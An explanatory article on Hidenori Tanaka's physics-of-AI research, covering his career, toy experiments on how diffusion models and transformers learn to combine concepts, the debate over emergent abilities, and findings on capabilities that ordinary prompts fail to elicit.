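# Hidenori Tanaka's physics-of-AI research: how abilities emerge in training and what fine-tuning changes

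## Who Hidenori Tanaka is, and what he means by a physics of AI

Hidenori Tanaka is a physicist who studies artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. He leads the Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group at NTT Research, the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese technology company NTT, and directs a programme on the "physics of intelligence" at Harvard University's Center for Brain Science. He and his co-authors train small networks on artificial data they design, and record when and in what order abilities appear, and how later training affects them.

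The subject exists because nobody writes a neural network's abilities by hand. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Some abilities appear abruptly during training, and others seem to vanish when a company trains the model further. It matters for safety whether those abilities are really gone, because developers rely on that further training to stop models from producing harmful material.

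### Career and posts

Tanaka grew up in Tokyo. According to the CV on his website, he finished a physics degree at Kyoto University in 2014 and a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard in 2018, under David Nelson and Michael Brenner. Most of his papers from those years are about self-replicating clusters of tiny particles, hot particles that attract one another in a cold bath, and the spread of engineered genes through a population. He first wrote about neural networks in 2018, in a mathematical paper with Nelson.

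He then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University with Surya Ganguli and Daniel Fisher. While there, he was a lead author of a 2019 paper on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue of the eye. The team took a deep network that reproduced the retina's responses and reduced it to small sub-circuits, which could serve as hypotheses about the real retina. Tanaka explained in NTT Research's *Rethinking Computation* that the brain is hard to describe with simple mathematical models, but one can imitate it with a complex network and then simplify the network. His later work applies the same approach to understanding the networks themselves.

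Tanaka joined NTT Research in December 2019, according to the company, though his CV gives 2020. He led a group on intelligent systems in its Physics & Informatics Lab. The lab signed a research agreement with Harvard's Center for Brain Science in 2021, and the group moved there in March 2022. In April 2024 NTT Research (2024) announced that its foundation would fund a fellowship programme at the center. The gift runs for two years, can be extended by up to three more, and would total over $1.7 million if renewed. Harvard administers the money, which can support two postdoctoral researchers.

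The Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group followed in April 2025 as a spin-off from the Physics & Informatics Lab. NTT Research's launch announcement (2025) named Tanaka, the research scientist Maya Okawa and the postdoctoral fellow Ekdeep Singh Lubana as its core team. An undated company page, NTT Research's *PAI Lab*, calls the group a "Lab" and lists Tanaka simply as a scientist in it. But the company's press release of July 6, 2026, *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently*, still calls it a "Group" and lists Tanaka as Group Leader and as Director of the Harvard programme. The press release is the better guide because it is dated. By then the group's work extended well beyond small models. Its three papers in that release concern how large language models organise emotions, how they form and update beliefs, and how several of them debating can settle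 on a biased consensus. One of the three lists Lubana's affiliation as the company Goodfire AI.

### Why physics

Tanaka's favourite comparison for AI is the steam engine. In the slides of a talk, *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, he lists three dates: the first commercially successful engine in 1712, Watt's engine and the industrial revolution in 1776, and Sadi Carnot's founding of thermodynamics in 1824. So engines ran for more than a century before anyone had a theory of them. He places ChatGPT, with a question mark, at the engine stage.

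A conventional computer executes an algorithm that a person has specified, so its theory consists largely of proofs. The abilities of a deep network instead emerge as data, model size and computing power grow. Tanaka concludes that researchers must first measure such systems and then build mathematical models of what they have measured, as physicists do. In *Computational Neuroscience*, an NTT Research interview from soon after he joined the company, he said he picks problems where new quantitative experiments make new theory possible. Neural networks allow many such experiments because anyone who owns a network can read every parameter at every moment of its training, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

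The process to be measured is simple to state. The researcher defines an error score, the loss, which is high when the network's outputs are wrong. At each step the computer works out in which direction a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves them the opposite way. Tanaka's slides write this as

q(t + η) = q(t) − η∇f(q),

where q stands for the parameters, f for the loss and ∇f for its slope. The number η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change at each step.

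His first projects at NTT dealt directly with this machinery. In 2020, he published SynFlow with Daniel Kunin, Daniel Yamins and Ganguli. It is a method of pruning (deleting parameters to make a network smaller) that chooses what to delete before training, without using any data or accidentally removing a whole layer. With Kunin and others, he then adapted Noether's theorem, which links the symmetries of a physical system to quantities that stay constant. If multiplying a layer's parameters by a common factor leaves the loss unchanged, the sum of their squares would stay constant under infinitely small training steps, and the theory predicts how it changes under real ones. In his experiments on concepts and fine-tuning, he carried over the approach more than the equations. He looks for a case simple enough to predict, then checks the prediction against a network.

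### Model experimental systems

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, with Tanaka as senior author, describe the method most fully in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a paper on image generators. They call it the "model experimental systems" approach and take the idea from biology, with a small network in the role of the mouse or fruit fly. Neuroscientists study these animals because they can control and dissect them. They use what they find to form hypotheses about neural mechanisms, which they then test on the human brain.

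Okawa and colleagues started from a puzzle about Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The model often produced lizards or goldfish in unusual colours when prompted, but when prompted for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead of the panda. They suspected that the training images contained no pandas of other colours, but this was hard to test in such a large collection, and even harder to separate from other explanations.

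So the researchers built a set of images whose contents they knew completely. Each image shows one object with three properties (shape, colour and size), each with two values, which makes eight possible combinations. Each image comes with a three-digit binary code that describes it, such as 000 for a large red circle. The researchers decide which combinations go into the training set of 5,000 images, and how often. They train a model, change one factor, train again and compare the results.

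The model is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. To prepare the training data, the researchers repeatedly add random noise to an image until only noise is left. The network then learns to undo a single step. It receives a noisy image and the code, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and the slightly cleaner image from one step earlier. To make a new image, the researchers start from pure noise and apply the trained network repeatedly, with the code guiding each step towards, say, a small blue triangle.

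This setup helps the researchers identify causes. If the model cannot draw a blue triangle, they know exactly how many blue objects and how many triangles it trained on, and can add ten more and test it again. Commercial image generators pass the user's words through a separate language model, so a failed picture may come from an error there rather than in the image-making network. The three-digit code removes this confounding factor by stating each property directly.

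The drawback is that nothing follows directly about large models, as Okawa and colleagues acknowledge. They write that findings in laboratory animals do not apply directly to human medicine, and that their own observations are likewise not definitive conclusions about modern large generative models. They claim to offer concepts, variables worth controlling, and hypotheses.

If anything, the comparison with biology slightly overstates how much toy models can tell us about commercial ones. A mouse result is evidence about people because mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. A toy diffusion model shares its training rule and general design with a commercial one, but its data are much poorer. Tanaka expects more to carry over because of a thesis he presents in his slides, that universal mechanisms of intelligence, in brains and in machines, arise from shared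 tasks and shared experience of the same physical world. This is a conjecture, and it also implies a limit. If the data shape the mechanism, then a mechanism found with circles and triangles will carry over only as far as real data have the same structure, which has to be tested case by case.

### Terms the experiments depend on

Models are usually trained in stages. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses a large dataset and gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset, usually with a lower learning rate. A chatbot, for example, learns grammar, facts and some programming during pretraining, then learns to respond politely and refuse certain requests during fine-tuning.

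An input or task is out-of-distribution if the training data contains nothing of its kind. Suppose a model has trained on red circles, red triangles and blue circles. A blue triangle is then out-of-distribution, even though the training data included both blue shapes and triangles. Producing one is a harder test than producing another red circle, which a model could do by memorising.

A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, can check thousands of generated images for something like a blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues trained one probe each for shape, colour and size; guessing would be right half the time. Researchers also attach probes to a model's internal activity, but those results need more care because a probe may find information that the model carries but never uses.

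The last distinction, between competence and performance, comes from the study of people. Someone who knows a language well may still stumble over a sentence when tired or when the question is confusing. Performance is what a person or a model produces when asked in the ordinary way, and competence is what either could produce under better conditions. For a model, better conditions might mean a different prompt, a direct change to its internal activity, or brief retraining.

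Papers in this field often use "capability" to mean something close to competence, but definitions vary. Okawa and colleagues define it as the ability to change one property of an image to a desired value. A bad test score is hard to interpret because the network may have an ability that the test fails to bring out. Retraining can uncover such an ability, but enough retraining can produce almost any behaviour, and at some point the experimenter is teaching the network a new ability instead of uncovering an old one. Much of the argument over hidden abilities is about where that point lies.

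### His public views on AI

Tanaka has spoken publicly about AI mostly at events organised by NTT, and the company's statements are easy to mistake for his. At Upgrade 2025, NTT's April research conference in San Francisco, he argued that harmony between humans and AI "is all about understanding", as Computer Weekly's *NTT Upgrade 2025* (2025) quotes him. He added that AI could be a "dream box" for the science of intelligence, and not just a black box, if researchers came to understand how the neurons inside a model work. In his prepared statement for the launch of the new group, he presented trustworthiness as the key to coexistence. The stronger claim, that ethics should come from within a model and not from "a patchwork of fine-tuning", is NTT's wording in its description of the group's mission, though it is broadly consistent with the fine-tuning study Tanaka co-authored.

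Computer Weekly reports that Tanaka has no doubt AI will end up more intelligent than humans. Ubergizmo's *NTT Research Launches New Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group* (2025) reports a weaker claim, that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence "in many dimensions". Both are paraphrases, and neither gives a date for this or a measure of intelligence. Computer Weekly also reports that the group wants to find where AI goes wrong, through bias or invented facts, and apply "medicine" to bad neural connections. The article attributes the medical comparison to the group, not to Tanaka personally, and describes no actual treatment.

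He was more informal with journalists at the same event. Acohido (2025), in *My Take*, quotes him comparing the handling of AI with parenting ("We need to guide it") and calling chatbots "new citizens" whose character people ought to choose deliberately. Kazu Gomi, the chief executive of NTT Research, gave the briefing's well-known line about Newton's apple, that with AI we know the apple drops but not which forces are at work. On its website, NTT goes further and hopes for laws of AI comparable to F = ma. The 2023 diffusion paper contains nothing on that scale and does not claim to.

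By 2026 Tanaka's attention had shifted towards the people who use AI systems. The psychiatrist Mai Uchida of Harvard Medical School joined his group in October 2025 to work on users' mental health and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree (NTT Research, 2025). At Upgrade 2026 Tanaka sat on a panel about trustworthy AI with Ece Kamar, who runs the AI Frontiers lab at Microsoft Research. NTT Research's summary, *Building Trustworthy and Safe AI* (2026), gives the theme and the speakers but does not report what they said.

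An article he wrote for the World Economic Forum that June, *Mental health AI use may be popular but is it safe* (Tanaka, 2026), is a much better source. He grants that chatbots can help people who have no therapist or who need support between appointments, but he objects to how developers check for safety. Content filters, moderation and training on human preferences all assess a reply at the moment the user receives it. A lonely person might ask for reassurance every night, get a kind and harmless answer each time, and slowly drift away from family and friends without any single reply failing these checks. He therefore wants evaluations that follow users over time, and systems that can recognise when reassurance does harm and when to suggest that someone go to bed, talk to a friend or see a doctor.

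He argues like a physicist, focusing on change over time rather than single moments, but offers no data. He also comes closest here to a view on governance, saying that policymakers should judge mental health systems by the dependence they create, their effect on users' relationships and how they optimise for engagement. He takes no position in these statements on catastrophic risk from AI or on the regulation of AI in general.

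## Why the ability to combine concepts appears suddenly

Researchers call an ability "emergent" when it is missing from smaller or less trained models and then appears abruptly as the model, its data or its training time grows. Such jumps worry people who work on AI safety because a dangerous ability might appear the same way. In 2023 Okawa and colleagues proposed that these jumps happen partly because many tasks need several skills at once, so a model keeps failing until it has learned the last skill and then quickly starts to succeed. They tested this on their artificial images of circles and triangles.

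### The cube of shapes

A concept class is a set of images that share the same values of chosen properties, such as small blue circles. Other details, like the object's position, can vary. The concept distance between two classes is the number of these properties in which they differ. Small blue circles are at distance 1 from large blue circles and distance 3 from large red triangles.

A concept graph shows each class as a point and draws a line between any two classes at distance 1. For the circles and triangles, the eight classes form the corners of a cube. The distance is only a rough estimate of how different two classes are, since it counts a change of colour and a change of shape equally.

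The researchers trained the model on large red circles and on the three classes that differ from them in one property: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked it for the other four classes. Large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles each differ from a training class in only one property. Small blue triangles differ from every training class in at least two, because the model had seen small things, blue things and triangles, but never two of these properties together.

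In every epoch (one pass through the 5,000 training images), the model generated 50 images for each class, and the three probes evaluated them. The score for a class is the product of the probabilities that the three probes assign to the right values. In the appendix version, an image counts only if all three probes predict the right values.

The model learned the training classes first, then the classes at distance 1, then the one at distance 2. It drew rough shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch, but nearly everything came out red until about the 10th. It began to draw blue objects at distance 1 around the 20th epoch, and did not produce small blue triangles until around the 40th. Colour was the bottleneck for that class, and shape was the bottleneck for small red triangles. The order by distance also held when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, and when they removed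 a network component called global attention.

Okawa and colleagues point out that blue was the rarer colour in training. But if the four training classes were equally common, triangles and small objects were just as rare as blue ones, so rarity alone would not explain why colour came last. Tanaka's later work on "concept signal" addresses this question.

### A toy model of the delay

The paper includes a short calculation to show how separate skills could produce a late jump. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of learning a given skill at each training step. The chance that it still lacks the skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has the skill is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a task needs n such skills and the model learns them independently, the chance that it has all of them is

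P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

Setting P to a threshold P* and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step.

With p = 0.05, the formula gives these times:

| Skills needed | Step at which P reaches 10% | Step at which P reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 4 | 17 | 72 |
| 8 | 28 | 85 |

Each doubling of the number of skills, n, adds only 13 or 14 steps before the model has a 90% chance of having them all, so the delay grows with the logarithm of n. Adding skills changes the early part of the curve more. After 20 steps, the model has a 64% chance of having any given skill but only a 3% chance of having all eight.

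Adding skills makes the curve look much steeper on a logarithmic time axis, but the rise takes slightly more steps. With one skill, P takes 15 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%, and with eight skills only about three times as long. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 57 steps with eight skills, compared with 42 with one. The toy model explains a long flat stretch followed by a rise that is quick compared with the wait, which is a weaker claim than saying the ability appears in a true jump.

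The calculation also makes the strong assumptions that the skills are independent, that the model never forgets one, and that it learns each one all at once. Because the last assumption builds in some of the abruptness, the calculation cannot explain why the model would learn a single skill, such as colour, suddenly.

### Is the suddenness only in the score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of score. The paper won a best paper award at the conference where Okawa and colleagues presented their work. If a language model's chance of getting one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, its chance of getting all five tokens of an answer right is roughly the fifth power of each number, or 0.03, 0.17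 and 0.59. A score that counts only fully correct answers therefore rises sharply even though the model improves smoothly on each token.

They tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but a score that counted wrong digits improved smoothly on the same outputs. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also produced "emergence" in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

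This applies to the shapes experiment, whose score is the same kind of product. Okawa and colleagues also computed an additive score, which gives separate credit for shape, size and colour and rises smoothly. They call that smoothness deceptive. A model that draws small red triangles when asked for small blue ones gets two thirds of the additive credit but fails every time.

So the two groups largely agree on the arithmetic, and Okawa and colleagues cite the mirage paper among concurrent work making similar claims. But the groups draw different conclusions from the arithmetic. In NTT Research's *AI Learning Curves and Neural Network Training*, Tanaka said of the dispute that "the story is not as simple as that". He made a comparison to learning quantum mechanics, which requires linear algebra, classical mechanics and electromagnetism. A student who lacks one of these is stuck, however well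 they are doing in the others.

Tanaka's reply works for tasks that really have parts. It is sensible to ask whether a model can draw a small blue triangle, and the answer did change within a fairly short stretch of training. But the product score gives no evidence of an abrupt change inside the network. The late rise of the colour score alone is slightly better evidence, since it involves no product, but a probe that can only output "red" or "blue" could also make a gradual shift in hue look like a jump. A developer would have had some warning of the change by tracking the three properties separately, but very little by tracking only finished blue triangles.

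Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some that still appear when the score is changed. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, performance stayed flat until the models' pretraining loss fell below a certain value. It then improved even when the researchers measured the probability given to the right answer, a continuous score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reasonably argues that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

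### How many examples a concept needs

In a second set of experiments, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images of one training class from 0 to 300. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change colour quickly. It made little progress on changing shape until the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. Combinations absent from the training data needed more examples than the training classes did. Tanaka told NTT Research that a developer should plan for 10 to 100 times more training for such combinations when they involve something rare.

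Developers often try to remove harmful images from training data, but they can never catch every one. The researchers inferred that if a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept, a filter that leaves fewer than that may be good enough.

This is plausible, but results in the same paper suggest caution. Ten images out of 5,000 is 0.2% of the data, so a filter would have to be very thorough to block an easy concept, and nobody knows in advance which concepts are easy. The model also learned to draw small blue triangles without having seen any, so removing every image of a harmful combination may fail if its harmless parts remain. Later tests of filtering on large models, which belong with the discussion of fine-tuning, are better evidence.

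### A repair that failed

The researchers also designed a training set to mislead the model. It contained large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles, so every small object was a triangle. This was a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that is not part of the task. When they asked for small circles, red or blue, the model drew small triangles.

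They then tried to correct this by fine-tuning. Adding large blue triangles did not help, even with a learning rate as high as in the original training. Adding small red or small blue circles, which the model had been getting wrong, caused a different problem because the new class overwrote what the model had learned before. For example, the model began to get the colour and shape of large blue triangles wrong.

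The team also trained on four mirrored layouts of the cube, two based on the misleading set and two on the ordinary one. In each pair, one layout produced unwanted triangles and the other worked for every class. So whether the model goes wrong depends on which shapes and sizes fill which roles, and even the ordinary design can fail in some orientations. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can fail to undo a bias in a small model, but not how often that happens.

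The test on real pictures gave mixed results too. The researchers used 15,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. Accuracy again rose for the classes at distance 1 before the class at distance 2. But it rose for one class at distance 1 before the training classes, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of women in the data. Some classes never reached full accuracy, which they attribute to limited training time. Classifier errors may also have lowered the scores, since the classifiers were right 96%, 86% and 95% of the time on real photographs. If their errors are independent, even a perfect generator would score only about 78%.

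### From images to language

Language models can combine skills in far more ways than the eight corners of a cube can represent. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up led by Rahul Ramesh with Tanaka as an adviser, studied this larger range of combinations. The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each function replaces every symbol with another, like a simple cipher. Each of the five positions can hold one of four functions or "do nothing", which gives 5^5 = 3,125 possible sequences.

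After training on only 30 to 100 of these sequences, the model could carry out nearly all 3,125 if it wrote down the result after each function. When it had to give the final answer directly, it failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 sequences. Ramesh and colleagues think this is because the network must then apply every function in a single pass through its layers. If it computes one function in an early layer and another in a late one, it can apply them in that order but not in reverse, unless it learns several copies of each.

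Two of their results do not fit the simple picture in which a model learns the parts first and then combines them. A model trained on the functions one at a time learned all of them but could not combine them. The diffusion model could combine changes after seeing only single ones, so learning every part is sometimes enough, but not always. The order of learning also depended on the data. When trained on single functions and a few combinations, the model mastered short combinations before long ones. With 25 random combinations, it did better on the long ones first, and with 50 this pattern disappeared.

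In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, with Tanaka as senior author, tried to predict when a jump will occur. They first proposed a stricter definition of emergence, which requires more than a sudden rise in a score. Performance on a task must improve nonlinearly, several tasks must improve together, and the model must at the same point learn some structure in the data that these tasks depend on.

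The transformer learned an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, such as that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. It picked up the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together, and went from getting almost no sentences correct to getting almost all of them correct. Soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and at building sentences from given words.

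The loss fell sharply at the same point. This is stronger evidence against a mirage than anything in the shapes experiment, because the loss is continuous and is what training reduces. Lubana and colleagues also object that smooth scores can be poor measures. For example, a score that gives partial credit for each correct digit rates 22 and 11 equally as answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

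The model is slower to learn which descriptions suit which things, and percolation theory applies to this kind of learning. The theory describes how scattered links join into one large network. Here, each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins each pair that the model has seen together. If it has seen "tall man", "walking man" and "tall lawyer", a path runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walking", and the model might infer that lawyers walk. With few lines, the dots form only small, separate clusters, and most such inferences are impossible. Once the number of lines passes roughly the square root of (things × properties), a large connected cluster forms. In the experiment, each category had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of the 162,000 possible links would be enough.

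The theory predicts that the transition is delayed in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. This held for the descriptions in sentences that the model wrote freely. But for unscrambling sentences, the delay grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, and nearly as its square when the researchers doubled the number of things. They have no explanation for this. So the theory predicts how one transition moves in an artificial language that its makers fully understand. Nobody could yet use it to forecast a commercial model's abilities, because they would first have to identify the relevant structure.

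### What helps image models combine concepts

Other groups have since returned to image models to study which design choices affect whether a model learns to combine concepts. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) used Okawa's shapes task to compare a diffusion model with MaskGIT, a generator that assembles images from a fixed stock of discrete codes. The diffusion model learned the unseen combinations, while MaskGIT largely did not. The researchers swapped one component at a time and traced most of the gap to the training objective. Models combined concepts well when trained to predict continuous values and poorly when trained to choose among discrete codes. Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT closed part of the gap.

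They also found that how suddenly the ability appears depends on design choices. The same diffusion model learned new combinations gradually when it worked on continuous compressed images and more abruptly when the compression was discrete, though it ended up about equally good. It usually failed on some new combinations if the researchers hid each property from its instructions 10% of the time during training, and captions on the web leave out far more than that. Continuous objectives also did better on faces and driving videos, and in a small test on a language model, where they scored 12% against 5% on problems that combined two rules.

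In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape in the training images, and found that showing more distinct combinations helps more than showing more images of each. They also tested something close to the independence that the toy model assumes. When they asked for one property outside the range seen in training, the model mostly still got the others right, although an unfamiliar position could make it get size, rotation and shape wrong too. This supports the assumption only indirectly because they tested trained models, and skills that fail separately may still have helped one another during learning.

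Their results also show the limits of combining concepts. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels could draw them up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Combining known values is different from going beyond them, and apparently easier. Chance also affected the results. Of ten training runs on rotation that differed only in their random starting point, four handled every unseen angle and three failed badly.

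A model may also contain more than its usual instructions can bring out. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a trained diffusion model one example image of a combination it had never learned. Their method searches the model for typical images that resemble parts of the example, then merges them into a guide for drawing new images. On coloured digits and faces, this worked better than using the example alone or the nearest class the model knew. The example image makes the task easier than drawing from a description, but the material for the new combination still came largely from the trained model, even though no instruction available to the model would have produced that combination.

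## What decides the order in which concepts are learned, and when abilities stay hidden

In the 2023 shapes experiment, the model learned colour last, and the rarity of blue could not explain why. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that a model learns a concept faster when that concept has a larger effect on the image. It also found that a model can gain the ability to draw a combination of concepts it has not seen well before an ordinary prompt will produce it.

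Core Francisco Park came up with the measure of how much a concept matters to the image. Lubana proposed that abilities might be present but hidden, and Park and Andrew Lee led the tests of that idea. Tanaka suggested tracking the model's progress in what the team calls concept space, and he and Lubana supervised the project.

### Concept space and concept signal

Concept space is a coordinate system with one axis per concept. To place a model in it, the researchers ask the model for small blue circles and use the probes to classify the results. The probability of "blue" gives the horizontal position and the probability of "small" gives the vertical one. A model that always draws small blue circles sits at (1, 1), and one that always draws small red circles sits at (0, 1). Repeating this throughout training gives a path, which shows what the model draws when it fails as well as the failure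 itself. An accuracy curve would show only the failure.

The concept signal measures how strongly an image changes when the value of one concept changes. If G is the process that turns a list of concept values z into an image, the signal of concept i is |∂G/∂z_i|. The signal for colour is strong when the choice is between bright red and bright blue, and weak when it is between two shades of purple. A mistake about a concept with a strong signal adds more to the training loss, so each training step corrects it more.

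Park and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and kept small blue circles for testing. Each prompt gave the size as a number and the colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. At high contrast, red was about (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). At low contrast, they were (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The researchers also varied the difference between large and small. When they brought two classes closer together, they reduced the variation within each class in proportion, so that a model could not produce the unseen class just by extending the variation in its training images.

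They defined learning speed as one divided by the number of training steps a model needs to reach 80% accuracy on a concept in the unseen class. Models learned colour faster when the colour contrast was higher, and size faster when the size difference was bigger. This could explain why models learned colour last in the 2023 study, if changing red to blue altered those images less than changing the shape or size. The idea is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody knows the process G that produced them, so nobody can calculate the signal.

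The models' early mistakes also depended on which concept had the stronger signal. A model asked for small blue circles first drew small red ones if size had the stronger signal, and large blue ones if colour did. The researchers call this "concept memorization", since the model responds to an unfamiliar request with a familiar class. The model's output then turned sharply towards the right answer. If one signal was much stronger than the other, the model went further in the wrong direction and took longer to recover. The turn did not stand out in the loss or accuracy curves, so a developer who watched only those could unknowingly stop training too early.

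The paper reproduces these paths with an equation in which the model first moves towards the wrong class, and then its target gradually shifts to the right one. But the researchers put that shift in by hand, so the equation doesn't explain why the paths turn.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Lubana suspected that a model gains the ability to draw small blue circles at the turn, even though its images are still wrong then. To test this, the team saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and tried three ways of getting each one to draw small blue circles.

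They began with ordinary prompts, which used the same range of values as training. Then they tried exaggerated prompts, asking for a much bluer blue than any in the training data. The normal value was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and they went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). They tried five values and reported the best result.

The last method changed the model's internal activity. A small part of the network, the input module, converts the prompt into a longer list of numbers, h, which the image-making part then uses. The team replaced h with

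h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large,

where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that point towards "blue" and "large". They tried four values each for the strengths α and β.

In all five training runs, which had different random starting points, the exaggerated prompts and the internal changes both produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. Ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Park and colleagues define a capability without reference to any particular way of prompting, so by their definition the models had this capability from about step 6,000, and it was hidden for as long as ordinary prompts failed.

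The gap between ordinary prompts and internal changes was wider on the CelebA photographs. The team left women with hats out of the training data, and after 2 million steps an ordinary prompt for one still mostly produced a woman without a hat. Changes inside the model could produce women with hats, and their success rate rose at around 500,000 steps. A second test, with smiling women as the missing class, also showed a sharp turn. The main text describes this as learning to generalize, but the appendix reports that the model had not fully succeeded after 2 million steps.

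Incomplete captions can also hide an ability. The researchers trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and removed the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles. The more often they did this, the more the model treated redness as part of being a triangle. When asked for a blue triangle, it drew a purple one, and eventually a red one. With half of these prompts incomplete, ordinary requests for blue triangles still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, although exaggerated prompts worked perfectly after about 1,000. Image generators that draw red strawberries when asked for yellow ones may have the same problem, since few captions mention that a strawberry is red.

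### Does the intervention supply the ability?

A sceptic could say that the ability came partly from the researchers' push, and that the model had no hidden ability to reveal. The researchers knew the right answer, pushed the model towards "blue" and away from "large", and tried several strengths until one worked.

The timing is good evidence against the simple form of this objection. The same pushes failed on checkpoints from before the turn, so they cannot be enough by themselves. The two methods act on different parts of the model, yet both began to work at nearly the same step, and that step was nearly the same in all five runs. The team also tried classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens a prompt's influence on the image, and found that it helped with small blue circles only after the turn.

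In another experiment, the team put the input module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run, without pushing the model towards the answer. In some runs, the older image-making part then drew small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting at about the same training step as with the other methods. This suggests that the image-making part could already draw them, while the input module was still learning to turn prompts into the input it needed. In other runs the swap did not work. The main text states the result more confidently than the appendix, which concludes only that the two parts might take on separate roles in some runs.

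So something the model needs for small blue circles does appear around step 6,000, but it is less clear whether this is the whole ability. A model that can draw a thing but cannot connect it to the request lacks a part of the skill that its users care about. The earlier failures also rule out only the methods and strengths that the team tried, so Park and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that no method of prompting could have worked earlier.

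A simpler explanation could also account for part of the gap. The most extreme prompt lies about 4.5 times as far from the midpoint between red and blue as the ordinary one. If the model's response to colour in small objects grows gradually, an exaggerated prompt will produce a visibly blue circle while the response is still too weak for an ordinary prompt to do so. The ability would then be partly developed and amplified by the experimenter, rather than complete and hidden.

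The paper presents its general claim, that generative models acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, as a hypothesis. In a small demonstration on Stable Diffusion, exaggerated prompts improved some unusual combinations, but the researchers did not train that model and could not check when it acquired the ability.

### Why a model can approach the answer and then retreat

In *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), Yongyi Yang, Park and colleagues, with Tanaka as last author, looked for the mathematics behind these paths. They observed that a perfect image generator and the probes together copy the input. If the prompt specifies "blue, small", the probes detect "blue, small" in the picture. So they dropped the images and trained networks to copy points.

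Each concept has its own axis. The training points for concept k form a cluster at distance μ_k from the origin along that axis, and μ_k represents the concept signal. The spread of the points along the axis, σ_k, represents the variety in the data. With two concepts, the clusters lie around (μ₁, 0) and (0, μ₂). The test point, (μ₁, μ₂), combines the two concepts and lies far from both clusters.

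The simplest network has one layer and multiplies its input by a table of numbers, W. If these start close to zero, the output for concept k at the test point grows with training time t as

μ_k(1 − e^(−a_k·t)), where a_k = σ_k² + μ_k²/s

and s is the number of clusters. The rate a_k is the average squared value of coordinate k in the training data. Every cluster contributes the spread σ_k², but only one cluster in s is displaced along that axis.

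For two concepts with μ = (1, 2) and σ = 0.05 for both, the learning rates are about 0.5 for the weak concept and 2.0 for the strong one. The strong concept reaches 90% of its correct value after 1.15 time units, when the weak one is at 44%. The weak one takes about 4.6 units to reach 90%. Doubling the signal therefore makes learning about four times as fast. More variety in a concept also speeds up learning, and in the experiments enough extra variety in the weak concept reversed the order of learning.

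This curve has the same shape as the one for a single skill in the 2023 toy model of delays. The researchers assumed the rate of learning in that model, but here it follows from the data. The one-layer network still learns each concept independently, so each output rises steadily, and the path bends towards the strong concept without ever turning back.

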